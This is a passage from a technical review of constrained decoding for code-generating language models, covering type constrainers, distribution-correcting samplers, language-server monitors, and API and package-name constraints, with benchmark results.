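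This gives 24 comparisons between constrained and unconstrained decoding. Functional correctness was higher without constraints in all 24, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The gaps ranged from 1.4 to 10.0 percentage points. The following table compares the two studies on HumanEval at temperature 1.0, the setting that Mündler and colleagues used.

Programs that pass their unit tests, in percent:

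| Model | Mündler: no constraints | Mündler: failed programs redone under constraints | Biagiola: no constraints | Biagiola: every program constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
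| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

The two unconstrained columns never differ by more than 2.6 points, so the models and tasks behaved alike in both studies, but the effect of the constraints differed. Mündler and colleagues estimated the benefit of a constrainer that covers all of TypeScript, while Biagiola and colleagues measured the existing one, which covers only part of the language. Someone with a compiler can still get the benefit in the third column by generating freely, compiling, and constraining only after a failure, as Mündler and colleagues did.

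Even the compilation rate did not always improve when the constraints applied to everything. At temperature 1.0, it rose from 83.3% to 87.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 85.5% to 92.0% for CodeLlama 34B, but fell from 97.2% to 94.2% for Qwen2.5 32B. Many constrained programs reached the token or time limit before they were finished, so the guarantee didn't cover them. For Gemma 2 2B at this temperature, 9.5% of programs reached a limit with constraints and practically none without them.

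Unfinished programs explain only part of the loss. At temperature 0.1, constraints lowered Qwen2.5 32B's correctness on HumanEval by 10 points, although only 3.5% of its programs hit a limit. In some of the remaining failures, the constrainer crashed, which suggests the software is immature. In others, the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

### How refusing valid code misleads a model

Biagiola and colleagues trace the damage to incompleteness. When a constrainer refuses valid code that a model was likely to write, the model has to continue with something it considers less likely, and they call the resulting distortion incompleteness bias. To look for it, they calculated how improbable each finished program was according to the unconstrained model. For a program of *n* tokens, the measure is

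−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*tᵢ*)

where *p*(*tᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token after the ones before it. Higher values mean less natural programs.

At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less natural than unconstrained ones on 22.5% of tasks, averaged over models and collections, and more natural on 1.8%. Programs that reached a limit were the least natural. But on tasks where both methods produced a correct program, Gemma 2 2B's programs were equally natural under the two methods.

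This measure alone can't establish the cause, because a justified refusal also forces the model onto a less probable token. The wrongly refused programs mentioned earlier are more direct evidence. They made up 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. Mündler and colleagues' procedure would have left all 982 unchanged.

The palindrome counter is one of them. Without constraints, the model tests each number in a loop:

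```typescript
for (let i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
  if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) {
    evenCount++;
```

Under constraints, the model can't call `isPalindrome` before defining it, so after writing `is`, it completes the name as `isNaN`. Every value of `i` is a number, so `isNaN(i)` is always false. Later, the program defines a helper function, `isN`, meant to supply the missing logic, but never calls it. In other runs, the forced `isNaN` led the model to repeat the same text until it reached a limit.

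The constrainer prevented a reference to a name that was undefined at that point, but it did so by steering the model to an existing name unrelated to the task. The compiler would have reported an undefined name, whereas this mistake only shows up in testing.

### Training the model to fit the constrainer

If the constrainer can't cover the whole language, one can try to train the model to stay within the part it covers. Biagiola and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. They trained each model on the tasks where fewer than a tenth of its unconstrained programs satisfied the constrainer, about a quarter of each collection. The model wrote eight programs at a time for each task, and each program received a reward of 1 if the constrainer would accept it and 0 otherwise.

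The models adapted to the constrainer with training. The share of unconstrained programs that satisfied it rose from 72% to 92% on HumanEval and from 73% to 88% on MBPP, and far fewer constrained programs ran into limits. Qwen2.5 32B's correctness under constraints rose from 72.3% to 77.6% on HumanEval and from 70.1% to 76.3% on MBPP, but it still did better without constraints, at 82.0% and 80.1%.

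For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the gap between the two methods narrowed mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, while the constrained score barely moved, from 32.0% to 32.1%. The reward didn't depend on whether a program solved the task, so the model could earn it with well-typed programs that give wrong answers. The improvements may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tested the models on the full collections, which include the tasks the models had trained on.

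A reward that also reflects meaning might avoid this side effect. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains models to work under a grammar and uses an untouched copy of the model to compute two scores for each output. One measures how likely the output is given the input, and the other measures how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output. On three structured-output tasks, the method improved constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points when the decoder always took the most probable valid token. Both scores were necessary because each one alone favoured a different kind of degenerate output.

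### A complete grammar, and grammars with small gaps

Biagiola and colleagues switched from TypeScript to TOML to test the effect of constraints that reject nothing valid. TOML is a format for configuration files that popular Rust and Python tools use, and a typical line is `port = 8080`. It is simple enough for a grammar to cover every valid document. The grammar isn't quite sound, because it allows a document to define the same key (the name to the left of the equals sign) twice.

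The researchers gave models 100 specifications and asked for the matching TOML documents. They tried the complete TOML grammar and four versions that each forbid an unnecessary feature. One bans comments, and another bans dotted keys, a shorthand for nested settings that TOML can also express in another way. A third bans all optional spaces. The last bans only the optional space before the equals sign, so it allows `port= 8080` but not `port = 8080`.

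Documents that match the reference, in percent (averages of ten runs):

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before `=` | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model, Gemma 2 2B, the most. About 41% of its unconstrained documents were invalid, and with the grammar it overtook a model sixteen times its size. Qwen2.5 32B had less to gain because only 102 of its 1,000 unconstrained documents were invalid, and 66 of those had duplicate keys, which the grammar can't prevent. Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, the only 2026 model in either study, almost never made a syntax mistake, and the grammar made no difference to its score.

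Forbidding comments or dotted keys did no harm, but forbidding one optional space reduced the strongest model's score by 97%, and nearly all of its documents ran into a limit. Biagiola and colleagues conclude that even decorative spacing carries meaning for models. A plausible explanation is that the model puts almost all its probability on a space after a key's name. When the constrainer blocks that space, the grammar lets the model keep adding letters to the name indefinitely.

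The harm therefore depends on how strongly the model prefers the forbidden form, and only loosely on how much of the language is missing. This makes incompleteness hard to judge from a list of unsupported features, because omitting a trivial feature can ruin the output while omitting a rarely used one might do no harm. A better check is to run the constrainer over programs that the model wrote without constraints and count how many valid ones it rejects, as Biagiola and colleagues did with the 4,231 TypeScript programs.

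Cesario (2026), in *Language Models Need Some Space*, draws a different practical lesson from the sensitivity to completeness. Cesario suggests reducing the variety that models encounter, so that a constrainer would have fewer model preferences to violate. This could be done by preprocessing the training data, designing languages with fewer ways to write the same thing, or changing the models' architecture.

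### Distortion without any wrong refusals

Checking one token at a time changes which programs a model tends to write, even if every rejection is justified. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a model writes two tokens, each A or B with equal probability, and only AA is invalid.

| Output | Model's probability | Correct probability once AA is excluded | Probability under masking |
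|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The model assigns equal probability to the three valid outputs, so each should appear a third of the time. Masking allows A as the first token because AB is valid. Half of the outputs therefore start with A, and masking then forces B as the second token. AB receives all the probability of the invalid output AA, which should be shared among the three valid outputs.

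The distortion gets worse when the model is confident. Suppose that after A the model gives B a probability of only 0.0001. AB should then make up about 0.01% of valid outputs, but masking still produces it half the time, about 5,000 times as often as it should.

*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this with real function names. The user has version 2.0 of PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and wants the rank of a matrix. The function for this was `torch.matrix_rank` in older versions and is `torch.linalg.matrix_rank` in version 2.0. The model gave the outdated name a probability of 57.44%, the current name 19.21%, and `torch.matrix_power`, which exists but does something else, 0.20%.

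A constrainer that checks names against the installed version rules out the outdated name. Under constrained decoding, `matrix_power` then had a probability of 57.70% and the current name 20.12%, even though the unconstrained model gives the current name almost a hundred times the probability of `matrix_power`. The model began with `matrix`, which had a probability of 60.46% and was allowed because other function names start that way. It added an underscore and then put 99.59% of its probability on `rank`. The constrainer blocked that token, and `power` was the most likely of the remaining options.

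This resembles the `isNaN` case, except that here every refusal by the constrainer was correct. The correct function was available throughout. The error arose because the decoder could not withdraw the token `matrix` after the constrainer ruled out the continuations that had given it most of its probability.

### Recovering the model's own preferences

The goal is to keep the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs and give every invalid output zero probability. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which generates complete outputs without constraints and discards the invalid ones. This gives exactly the right distribution, but it can take a very long time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was asked for test files for the database program SQLite,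 only 2 of 500 followed the required grammar.

To get the right distribution while writing token by token, a decoder has to look ahead. As Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues explain, Park and colleagues worked out the necessary correction in 2024 under the name grammar-aligned decoding. Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *c*(*t*) be the probability that the model, left to continue freely after *t*, would end up with a valid output. The decoder should then choose *t* with probability

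*p*(*t*) × *c*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*t′*) × *c*(*t′*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *t′*. Masking corresponds to setting *c* to 1 for every token that can still lead to something valid, however unlikely that is. In the two-token example, *c*(A) is 1/2 and *c*(B) is 1. The products are 1/4 and 1/2, so the decoder should start with A one time in three, which gives each valid output its proper share.

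Nobody can compute *c* exactly for a real model, because it depends on all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns *c* from failures. It first assumes that every continuation is valid. Whenever it generates an invalid sequence, it subtracts that sequence's probability from all the tokens that led to it and starts again. In the example, drawing AA once is enough. The probability of starting with A drops from 1/2 to 1/4, which becomes 1/3 after renormalising.

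Real constraints have far more dead ends, and ASAp has to find each one. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, its first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than samples from plain masking.

Later methods are designed to get most of the correction with less computation. Melcer and colleagues observe that masking and ASAp differ only in how far they go back after an error, with masking removing one token and ASAp discarding the whole text. Their method, AprAD, randomly picks a point in between. It tends to return to a recent position where the model gave other tokens substantial probability, because a different choice there is most likely to help.

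They tested all three on invented names. Their detector uses Pyright, a type checker for Python, to spot references to undefined names in unfinished code, and it stays silent in doubtful cases. Two sizes of the open model StarCoder2 wrote programs for BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that rely on libraries. These are the results for the 15-billion-parameter model on the 20% of tasks where the choice of method changed at least one program:

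| Method | Programs that pass their tests | Programs without a name error | Tokens generated per token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 21.4% | 83.1% | 1.00 |
| Masking | 22.1% | 93.0% | 1.01 |
| AprAD | 25.9% | 97.6% | 1.08 |
| ASAp | 26.1% | 97.6% | 1.56 |

Masking removed more than half of the name errors and raised correctness by less than one point. The methods that go back further also removed most of the errors that masking left, and raised correctness by between four and five points. Over the whole benchmark, the correctness gains shrink to 0.2 points for masking and 1.0 for the other two, because the detector never intervened on most tasks. The name-error count covers only crashes caused by undefined names, so it misses invented methods on real objects. This comparison is still the clearest evidence that going back further improves correctness, because the three methods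 used the same detector and differed only in what they did after it rejected code.

AprAD's advantage over ASAp grows when errors are very common. Melcer and colleagues also had a 7-billion-parameter model write short texts that avoid a given vowel. ASAp typically produced only a few words before it used up its 2,000 calls to the model. Masking finished the texts, but often by misspelling words, as in instructions for tying a "necktube". Human raters scored AprAD's texts almost as highly as unconstrained ones, although the test was small, with four raters and 25 prompts.

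Li and colleagues' AdapTrack also goes back to earlier tokens, with a chance that depends on how much probability a refusal has removed. In the PyTorch example, refusing `rank` lowers the correct probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps `matrix` only about 0.9% of the time (0.55/60.46). Otherwise it picks a different first token, which usually leads to the current function name. On API calls from real GitHub projects, AdapTrack improved accuracy over ordinary constrained decoding by up to 39% in relative terms.

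With a type constrainer, AdapTrack improved on constrained decoding by at most 7.8% on HumanEval and 6.4% on MBPP. That may not be enough to make constraints worthwhile, because in Biagiola and colleagues' HumanEval results at temperature 1.0, constrained decoding would have needed relative gains of 3% to 15%, depending on the model, to match unconstrained decoding.

Other methods correct whole outputs or estimate *c* in advance. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a valid output produced by masking, cut it at a random point and use the decoder to generate a new ending. They then choose between the old and new versions with a rule that compares their probabilities under the model, adjusted for how easily masking produces each one. Every version is valid, and with enough repetitions the results approach the correct distribution. When outputs from ten rounds were used as starting inputs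 for automated bug-hunting in SQLite, the tests covered 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for outputs from masking. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds up rejection sampling by ruling out whole groups of invalid continuations at once, while keeping the distribution exact.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, avoid repeated generation. They let a model write 1,000 outputs without constraints, note at each token which part of the grammar the text has reached, and record whether the finished output was valid. A small statistical model learns from these records to estimate *c*, and the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by that estimate. The simpler of their two full versions came closer to the correct distribution than masking on 12 of 14 small grammars and took no longer. On queries in the database language SQL,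 it did so in three of four cases. These tests measure closeness to the model's own distribution and don't show whether more of the outputs were correct.

All these methods restore the model's preferences only among the outputs that the constrainer accepts. They could make the palindrome failure less severe, because a decoder that can go back and replace `is` might write the test directly inside the loop. But they can't recover the program the model would have written without constraints, with its helper function at the bottom, as long as the constrainer treats that program as invalid.

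## Can a project's symbols and API specifications keep a model to names that exist?

The TypeScript constrainer in the last two sections covers the attributes of numbers and strings, but not the classes a programmer has defined or the libraries a project imports. A model can't have learned a private project's names from its training data, so looking them up matters most. A decoder can use a language server, which tracks the project's own symbols, a library's documentation, which describes its functions, or a web service's specification, which lists its endpoints. Researchers have built constrainers from all of these sources, with very uneven results.

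### A lookup at every dot

When a programmer types a dot after a variable, the editor gets a list of the variable's attributes from the language server and shows it in a menu. *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduces monitor-guided decoding, which restricts the decoder to attributes on that list.

Their running example is a Java method that has to return an object describing a server. The model has reached this point:

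```java
return ServerNode.Builder.newServerNode().
```

Another file defines the class `ServerNode.Builder`. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the small open model SantaCoder continued with the plausible names `host` and `port`. The class has neither, so the compiler reported that it could not find the symbols. The real names are `withIp` and `withPort`.

The monitor is a program that runs alongside the model. Most of the time it is in a waiting state and the model writes freely. At the dot, it acts as follows:

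1. The text now ends with an object and a dot, which is the monitor's trigger.
2. The monitor sends the unfinished code to the language server. The server uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to work out that the expression before the dot has the type `ServerNode.Builder`.
3. The server returns the attributes of that type, including `withIp`, `withPort` and `newServerNode`. The monitor stores this list.
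4. The monitor compares every token in the model's vocabulary with the list. A token is valid if a listed name starts with it. It is also valid if it completes a listed name and continues with a character that can't belong to a name, such as an opening bracket. The decoder reduces the probability of all other tokens, including `host`, to practically zero.
5. After the model writes a token, the monitor deletes the names that don't start with it and removes it from the front of those that do.
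6. Once a token ends the name, the monitor returns to waiting.

In the example, the list shrinks like this:

| Token written | What the monitor allows next |
|---|---|
| `.` | beginnings of `withIp`, `withPort`, `newServerNode`, … |
| `with` | beginnings of `Ip`, `Port`, … |
| `Ip` | a character that ends the name, such as `(` |
| `(` | anything, because the monitor is waiting again |

If the server returns an empty list at the start, the system abandons the attempt.

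Masking was too slow with Mündler and colleagues' type engine, but Agrawal and colleagues' monitor checks types only once per dot and otherwise just compares strings. Even so, their unoptimised prototype increased the average time per completion from 22.6 to 41.3 seconds for a 6-billion-parameter model.

The monitor also guarantees less than a completion engine. It checks only the name that follows each dot, so the model can still leave out a bracket or pass a value of the wrong type.

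### Results on Java projects

Agrawal and colleagues tested the technique on 100 Java projects from GitHub, all published after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the names in them before. They selected 1,420 methods of at least seven lines and cut each one off at up to ten different dots, which gave 10,538 unfinished methods. A model wrote the rest of each method, and the researchers put the result back into its project and rebuilt the whole project.

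Each model had six attempts at every unfinished method. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Model | Parameters | Compiles, model alone | Compiles, with monitor | Next name correct, model alone | Next name correct, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 350 million | 52.43 | 65.37 | 76.94 | 83.80 |
| CodeGen | 2 billion | 57.01 | 70.91 | 81.11 | 87.32 |
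| CodeGen | 6 billion | 58.64 | 72.28 | 81.55 | 87.35 |
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 59.97 | 73.03 | 82.40 | 88.42 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 62.66 | 74.26 | 86.18 | 91.19 |

The monitor raised the compilation rate by 12 to 14 percentage points for every model. With the monitor, the smallest model's code compiled more often than the largest model's code did without it, although the largest has 500 times as many parameters. These models are several generations old, so the rates don't predict how often code from current models would compile.

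The monitor's larger benefit for names that split into many tokens is more likely to last, because newer models may have learned more public libraries but will still need a source for a private project's names. Models split unusual names into many tokens, and every model's accuracy fell sharply as the number of tokens rose. For names of four or more tokens, the longest group, the monitor raised the share of correct names by 22% to 28% in relative terms, compared with 6% to 9% over all names. Such names are common in real projects, and about 37% of the test methods contained at least one.

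The study did not run unit tests, so it doesn't show how many of the newly compiling methods were correct. Its closest measure of correctness is the share of the original method's code that the model reproduced before first departing from it. This share rose by only one to two points, from 32.1% to 34.3% for SantaCoder. The measure is rough because a method can differ from the original and still be correct. But the gap between the gains in compilation and in matching code resembles the one in Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript results, where many programs that newly compiled still failed their tests.

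### Errors that a list of names can't prevent

Even with the monitor, 26% to 35% of the unfinished methods had no compiling version among six attempts. A variation on the server example shows one reason. Agrawal and colleagues replaced `withIp` and `withPort` with a single method, `withIpPort(ip, port)`. Under the monitor, SantaCoder picked the new method but passed it only one argument, then called it a second time. When the researchers added a second monitor that counts arguments, the model passed two arguments and correctly finished with a call to `build()`.

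Monitors can have other triggers. One acts after the Java keyword `new` and allows only classes from which a program can create objects. Another acts after `case` and allows only the named values of the relevant type. A third enforces the order of calls, which Android's media player restricts strictly. In one test, the player had already stopped, and SantaCoder without the monitor called `stop()` again, which the rules forbid. The monitor allowed only the legal call, `reset()`. The tests cover ten hand-picked examples in Java, C# and Rust, too few to estimate how often such monitors would help.

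The language server introduces mistakes of its own because it has to analyse unfinished code, using rules of thumb that can suggest wrong names or omit right ones. Every omission makes the monitor reject valid code, the same kind of incompleteness that misled models in the TypeScript experiments. But a language server also covers some names that a search of the project's source files would miss. Many Java projects use tools that generate classes during the build, and the server that Agrawal and colleagues used can list the attributes of those classes.

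### What came after the monitor

Later systems have extended the idea. Mündler and colleagues' constrainer checks types at every token instead of only at dots. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues pass unfinished code to the real compiler and return its errors to the model. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies monitoring to package names.

Li and colleagues' AdapTrack addresses the weakness that led to `matrix_power` in the earlier PyTorch example. All masking has this weakness, including the monitor's. The researchers measured it using TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that changed its interface in version 2. Version 1 functions still work in version 2, but only under a longer prefix. Without information about which version the user has, a model will give some probability to both forms, and a constrainer can rule out the one that the installed version lacks.

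On tasks written to bring out this conflict, going back to earlier tokens produced up to 4.6 times as many correct calls as ordinary constrained decoding. On code from real GitHub projects, the largest gain was 39%. The conflict evidently matters less in everyday code. In both cases, going back a short distance was enough, which limits the extra computation.

### Grammars built from library documentation

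Java programs declare their types, so a language server can fairly easily work out the type of whatever comes before a dot. Python programs usually don't, so Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried a simpler source of facts, the docstrings of Python libraries. A docstring is a description that programmers write inside a function's code, and Python can retrieve it automatically.

Their program collects a library's docstrings, extracts the functions, parameters and constants, and writes a grammar rule for each function. It joins these rules to a grammar of Python, which they converted by hand in about four hours. The combined grammar allows any text until a library's name or usual abbreviation appears. After `np.` or `numpy.`, for example, the model must continue with a name from the documentation of numpy, a library for numerical computing. After `import`, it must name a module that comes with Python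 or is present in the test environment. Like Mündler and colleagues' decoder, theirs checks each token only after drawing it.

The researchers ran three small open models with and without the grammar on DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench, the task collections they used to count invented features.

| Tasks | Model | Invented features, no grammar | Invented features, with grammar | Pass@1, no grammar | Pass@1, with grammar |
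|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma2 2B | 10.4 | 12.6 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| DS-1000 | Granite 3B | 10.4 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| DS-1000 | Qwen3 8B | 6.7 | 6.6 | 34.2 | 29.9 |
| ODEX | Gemma2 2B | 5.4 | 4.8 | 23.5 | 20.8 |
| ODEX | Granite 3B | 8.9 | 8.2 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| ODEX | Qwen3 8B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 33.2 | 28.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma2 2B | 22.2 | 18.1 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| BigCodeBench | Granite 3B | 18.4 | 21.2 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
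| BigCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 7.6 | 8.2 | 40.9 | 38.5 |

All figures are percentages of responses. Invented features became rarer in six of the nine comparisons and more common in three. Correctness fell in six and rose in three. Qwen3 8B, the strongest model, lost 2.4 to 4.9 points on every collection.

Many of the failures counted as invented names remained despite the grammar, partly because the study's count, as described earlier, includes some crashes with other causes. The larger reason is that the grammar can't detect most invented names. The researchers examined 200 failures from each collection by hand and judged whether a grammar of this kind could ever detect them. It could have detected 18% of the failures in DS-1000, 10.5% in ODEX and 7% in BigCodeBench.

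The grammar recognises a library call by the text at its start. Suppose a program contains the line

```python
from sklearn.feature_extraction.text import CountVectorizer
```

and later calls `CountVectorizer(...)` with the invented parameter `punctuation_pattern`. The call doesn't begin with the library's name, so the grammar treats it as ordinary Python and accepts any parameter. The same happens with `sales.first_rows(5)`, the invented attribute from the first section, because `sales` is a variable and nothing in its name connects it to pandas. To make the connection, the constrainer would have to remember what earlier lines imported and assigned. A context-free grammar can't, and the software that the researchers used, llama.cpp, offers no way to add such a memory.

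In other cases the grammar rejects names that exist. TensorFlow programs often specify a number format with `tf.int32`, which is correct, but the docstrings don't list it, so the grammar marks it as an error and a model that would have written it has to write something else. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give such gaps in the documentation as one reason for the drop in correctness.

The researchers also show a case in which the grammar correctly blocked an invented parameter but did not make the model any more likely to choose the right one. The task was to draw a stem plot (a chart of points joined to a baseline by lines) and turn it sideways. Without the grammar, the model passed the invented parameter, `use_line_collection`. With it, the model passed three real parameters that control the style of the lines and markers, but the plot stayed upright.

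### Constraints from web API specifications

A call to a web service has more parts than a call to a function. It needs a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to send it, and a web address, which together identify the endpoint. Parameters can go in the address, a header or the body of the request. Most modern services describe all this in a standard format called OpenAPI, with a specification that lists every endpoint, its parameters and their types.

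Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, tested how well models remember such specifications. Their benchmark, WAPIIBench, has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four services: the project planner Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and the messaging service Slack. A language model wrote the tasks from the specifications, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. In one, the model has to create a calendar with a given name and time zone, and a correct answer has this form:

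```javascript
axios.post('https://www.googleapis.com/calendar/v3/calendars', {
  summary: 'Team holidays',
  timeZone: 'Europe/Paris'
});
```

`axios` is a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. The benchmark runs the generated code, intercepts the request before it leaves the machine, and compares it with the expected one. In one setting, the code given to the model ends at `axios.`, so the model has to choose both the endpoint and the parameters. In the other, the model is also given the correct endpoint and has to choose only the parameters.

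Among the open models that produced runnable code, 14% to 39% of web addresses were not in the specification. When given the correct endpoint, the models invented 6% to 31% of their parameters. No open model solved more than 40% of the tasks in either setting.

The same group then built a constrainer. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, wrote a program that translates an OpenAPI specification into regular expressions, which are patterns that describe permitted text. Like the monitor, these patterns are inactive until a trigger appears, in this case `axios.`, and then narrow the choice in stages. In the calendar example:

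1. After `axios.`, the model can choose only a method that the service uses somewhere.
2. After `post(`, it can write only an address for which the specification defines a POST request.
3. After the address, it can name only parameters of that endpoint, each in its proper place and none of them twice.
4. After `summary:`, it can write only a value of the right type or a variable.
5. It can't close the list until it has supplied every parameter that the endpoint requires.

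The patterns deliberately allow different spacing and quotation marks because models differ in style, and forcing a model out of its usual style can make it perform worse, as it did in Biagiola and colleagues' TOML experiment.

The 2026 study also added 28 tasks based on real JavaScript files from GitHub, covering 11 services. It tested 24 open models, 23 of which could run with constraints.

| Tasks | What the model has to choose | Correct without constraints | Responses with invented endpoints or parameters, without constraints | Average relative gain in correctness from constraints |
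|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPIIBench | endpoint and parameters | 13% | 31% | 209% |
| WAPIIBench | parameters only | 26% | 39% | 143% |
| From GitHub | endpoint and parameters | 47% | 29% | 69% |
| From GitHub | parameters only | 55% | 20% | 18% |

In the experiments, no model invented endpoints or parameters in any setting when constraints were applied. This follows from how the patterns work.

The gains in correctness look larger than they are. In the first row, average correctness slightly more than doubled, from 13% to 28%, whereas a gain of 209% would mean that it tripled. The researchers probably averaged the relative gains of individual models, and a model that starts at 3% can easily multiply its score. The two averages also cover different sets of models, because seven models wrote no runnable code without constraints and did not count towards the 13%. In the second row, correctness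 rose from 26% to 57%.

With constraints, some models overtook much stronger ones. Code Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, reached 72% with constraints when it only had to choose parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 59% on the same tasks without constraints. The researchers could not constrain GPT-4o, which is available only as an online service.

On the GitHub tasks, six of the 23 models became less accurate when they had to choose the endpoint, and three did when they only had to choose parameters. These tasks involve common uses of well-known services, which models probably saw often in training, so a specification had less to add. The monitor likewise helped most with the rarest names.

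The constraints also led to more unfinished or broken code. On WAPIIBench, the share of responses that ran fell from 92% to 81% when the model chose the endpoint, and from 98% to 85% when it chose only the parameters. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the constraints may distort the model's probabilities, the effect described in the previous section.

Even with constraints, most answers were wrong when the model had to choose the endpoint. The constraints ensure that the endpoint exists, but the model may choose the wrong one. Constrained answers were correct twice as often when the researchers supplied the endpoint, which suggests that choosing the right one accounts for much of the remaining difficulty.

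### Why the specification worked better than the docstrings

Whenever a model begins a name, a constrainer must determine which list of names applies at that point and whether that list is complete. The three systems vary in how well they do this.

| Source of names | How the constrainer finds the right list | What the source leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Language server | from the type of the expression before the dot | names that its rules of thumb miss |
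| Docstrings | from a library name or abbreviation at the start of the call | some real names, and the types of variables |
| OpenAPI specification | from the method and address in the request itself | some limits on values |

If the constrainer can't determine which list applies, it has to allow any name, and invented names survive, as `punctuation_pattern` did. If it applies a list that lacks the right name, the model can't give the correct answer at all. For example, if each task has only one correct name and 10% of those names are missing from the list, correctness under constraints can't exceed 90%, however good the model is. A strong model loses more from this than a weak one, since it would have written more of the missing names correctly.

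A web request avoids both problems. It contains its own method and address, so the constrainer doesn't have to trace a variable back through earlier lines. The API specification is also meant to list every endpoint and parameter, because programs read it as well as people. Docstrings can omit details because they are written for people, who can fill them in.

This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it by removing entries from a specification and measuring the effect. The studies also differ in language, models and tasks. WAPIIBench favours constrained decoding because its 395 tasks come from the same specifications as the constraints, so the correct endpoint is always on the list. For the GitHub tasks, the researchers excluded services that have no OpenAPI specification. A developer whose service has an outdated or partial specification would get results closer to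 those in the docstring study.

The constrainer's own design adds gaps. It allows only the most common way of writing a request with Axios, although the library accepts others that some models tend to use. When the model passes a variable, the constrainer can't check what the variable contains. It also doesn't enforce some rules that the specification does state formally, such as a requirement that a number be between 0 and 100. Maninger and colleagues left these rules out to keep the patterns manageable, but think they could feasibly be added.

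Rules that appear only in prose are harder to enforce. Google Calendar's `maxResults` parameter sets how many entries the service returns at once. The specification gives its type as an integer, but the upper limit of 250 appears only in the parameter's description, not in OpenAPI's field for maximum values. A constrainer that reads only the formal fields will therefore accept 1,000.

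## Can a registry lookup put an end to invented packages?

A constrainer must determine which list of names applies and whether that list is complete. Both are easy for package names. Python's installer, pip, can fetch a package from PyPI only if PyPI lists it, so the registry's list includes every valid name except those of private packages. Whether a package exists also doesn't depend on the rest of the program, so the constrainer doesn't have to trace variables or work out types.

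The list is also finite, which removes the mathematical obstacle that type constrainers face. A partial package name is acceptable if at least one listed name starts with it, and a program can always check this. A constrainer for package names can therefore be both sound and complete relative to its list.

### How PackMonitor works

Researchers at Tsinghua University built *PackMonitor* on this property. It constrains only the names that follow `pip install`, because applying the same rule to the whole answer would ban most English words. A parser sorts the text into prose, ordinary code and installation commands as the model writes it. When a line in a code block begins with `pip install`, the parser turns on the constraint until the line ends. One command can install several packages, so after each complete name the model may add a space and another name, or end the line.

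The researchers compiled the 706,618 names that PyPI listed at the time into an automaton. Each state represents the characters written so far in a name, and it has a transition for another character only if some listed name continues that way. The model can end a name only in an accepting state, where the characters form a complete listed name.

The automaton reads characters, but the model writes tokens of several characters each. A token trie connects the two by storing the model's vocabulary as a tree of characters, in which `pro`, `proto` and `protobuf` share a branch. The program walks through the tree and the automaton together. If the automaton can't accept `x` next, the program discards every token that starts with `x` without checking each one. Testing the whole vocabulary takes a few milliseconds at most, which is fast enough for masking.

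Building the automaton for 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, longer than the models needed for an average answer. PackMonitor therefore builds it once and loads the stored copy in under a tenth of a second. With this cache, answers took 7% to 28% longer than without constraints, and the largest average delay was about 0.6 seconds. Without the cache, they took roughly three to six times as long.

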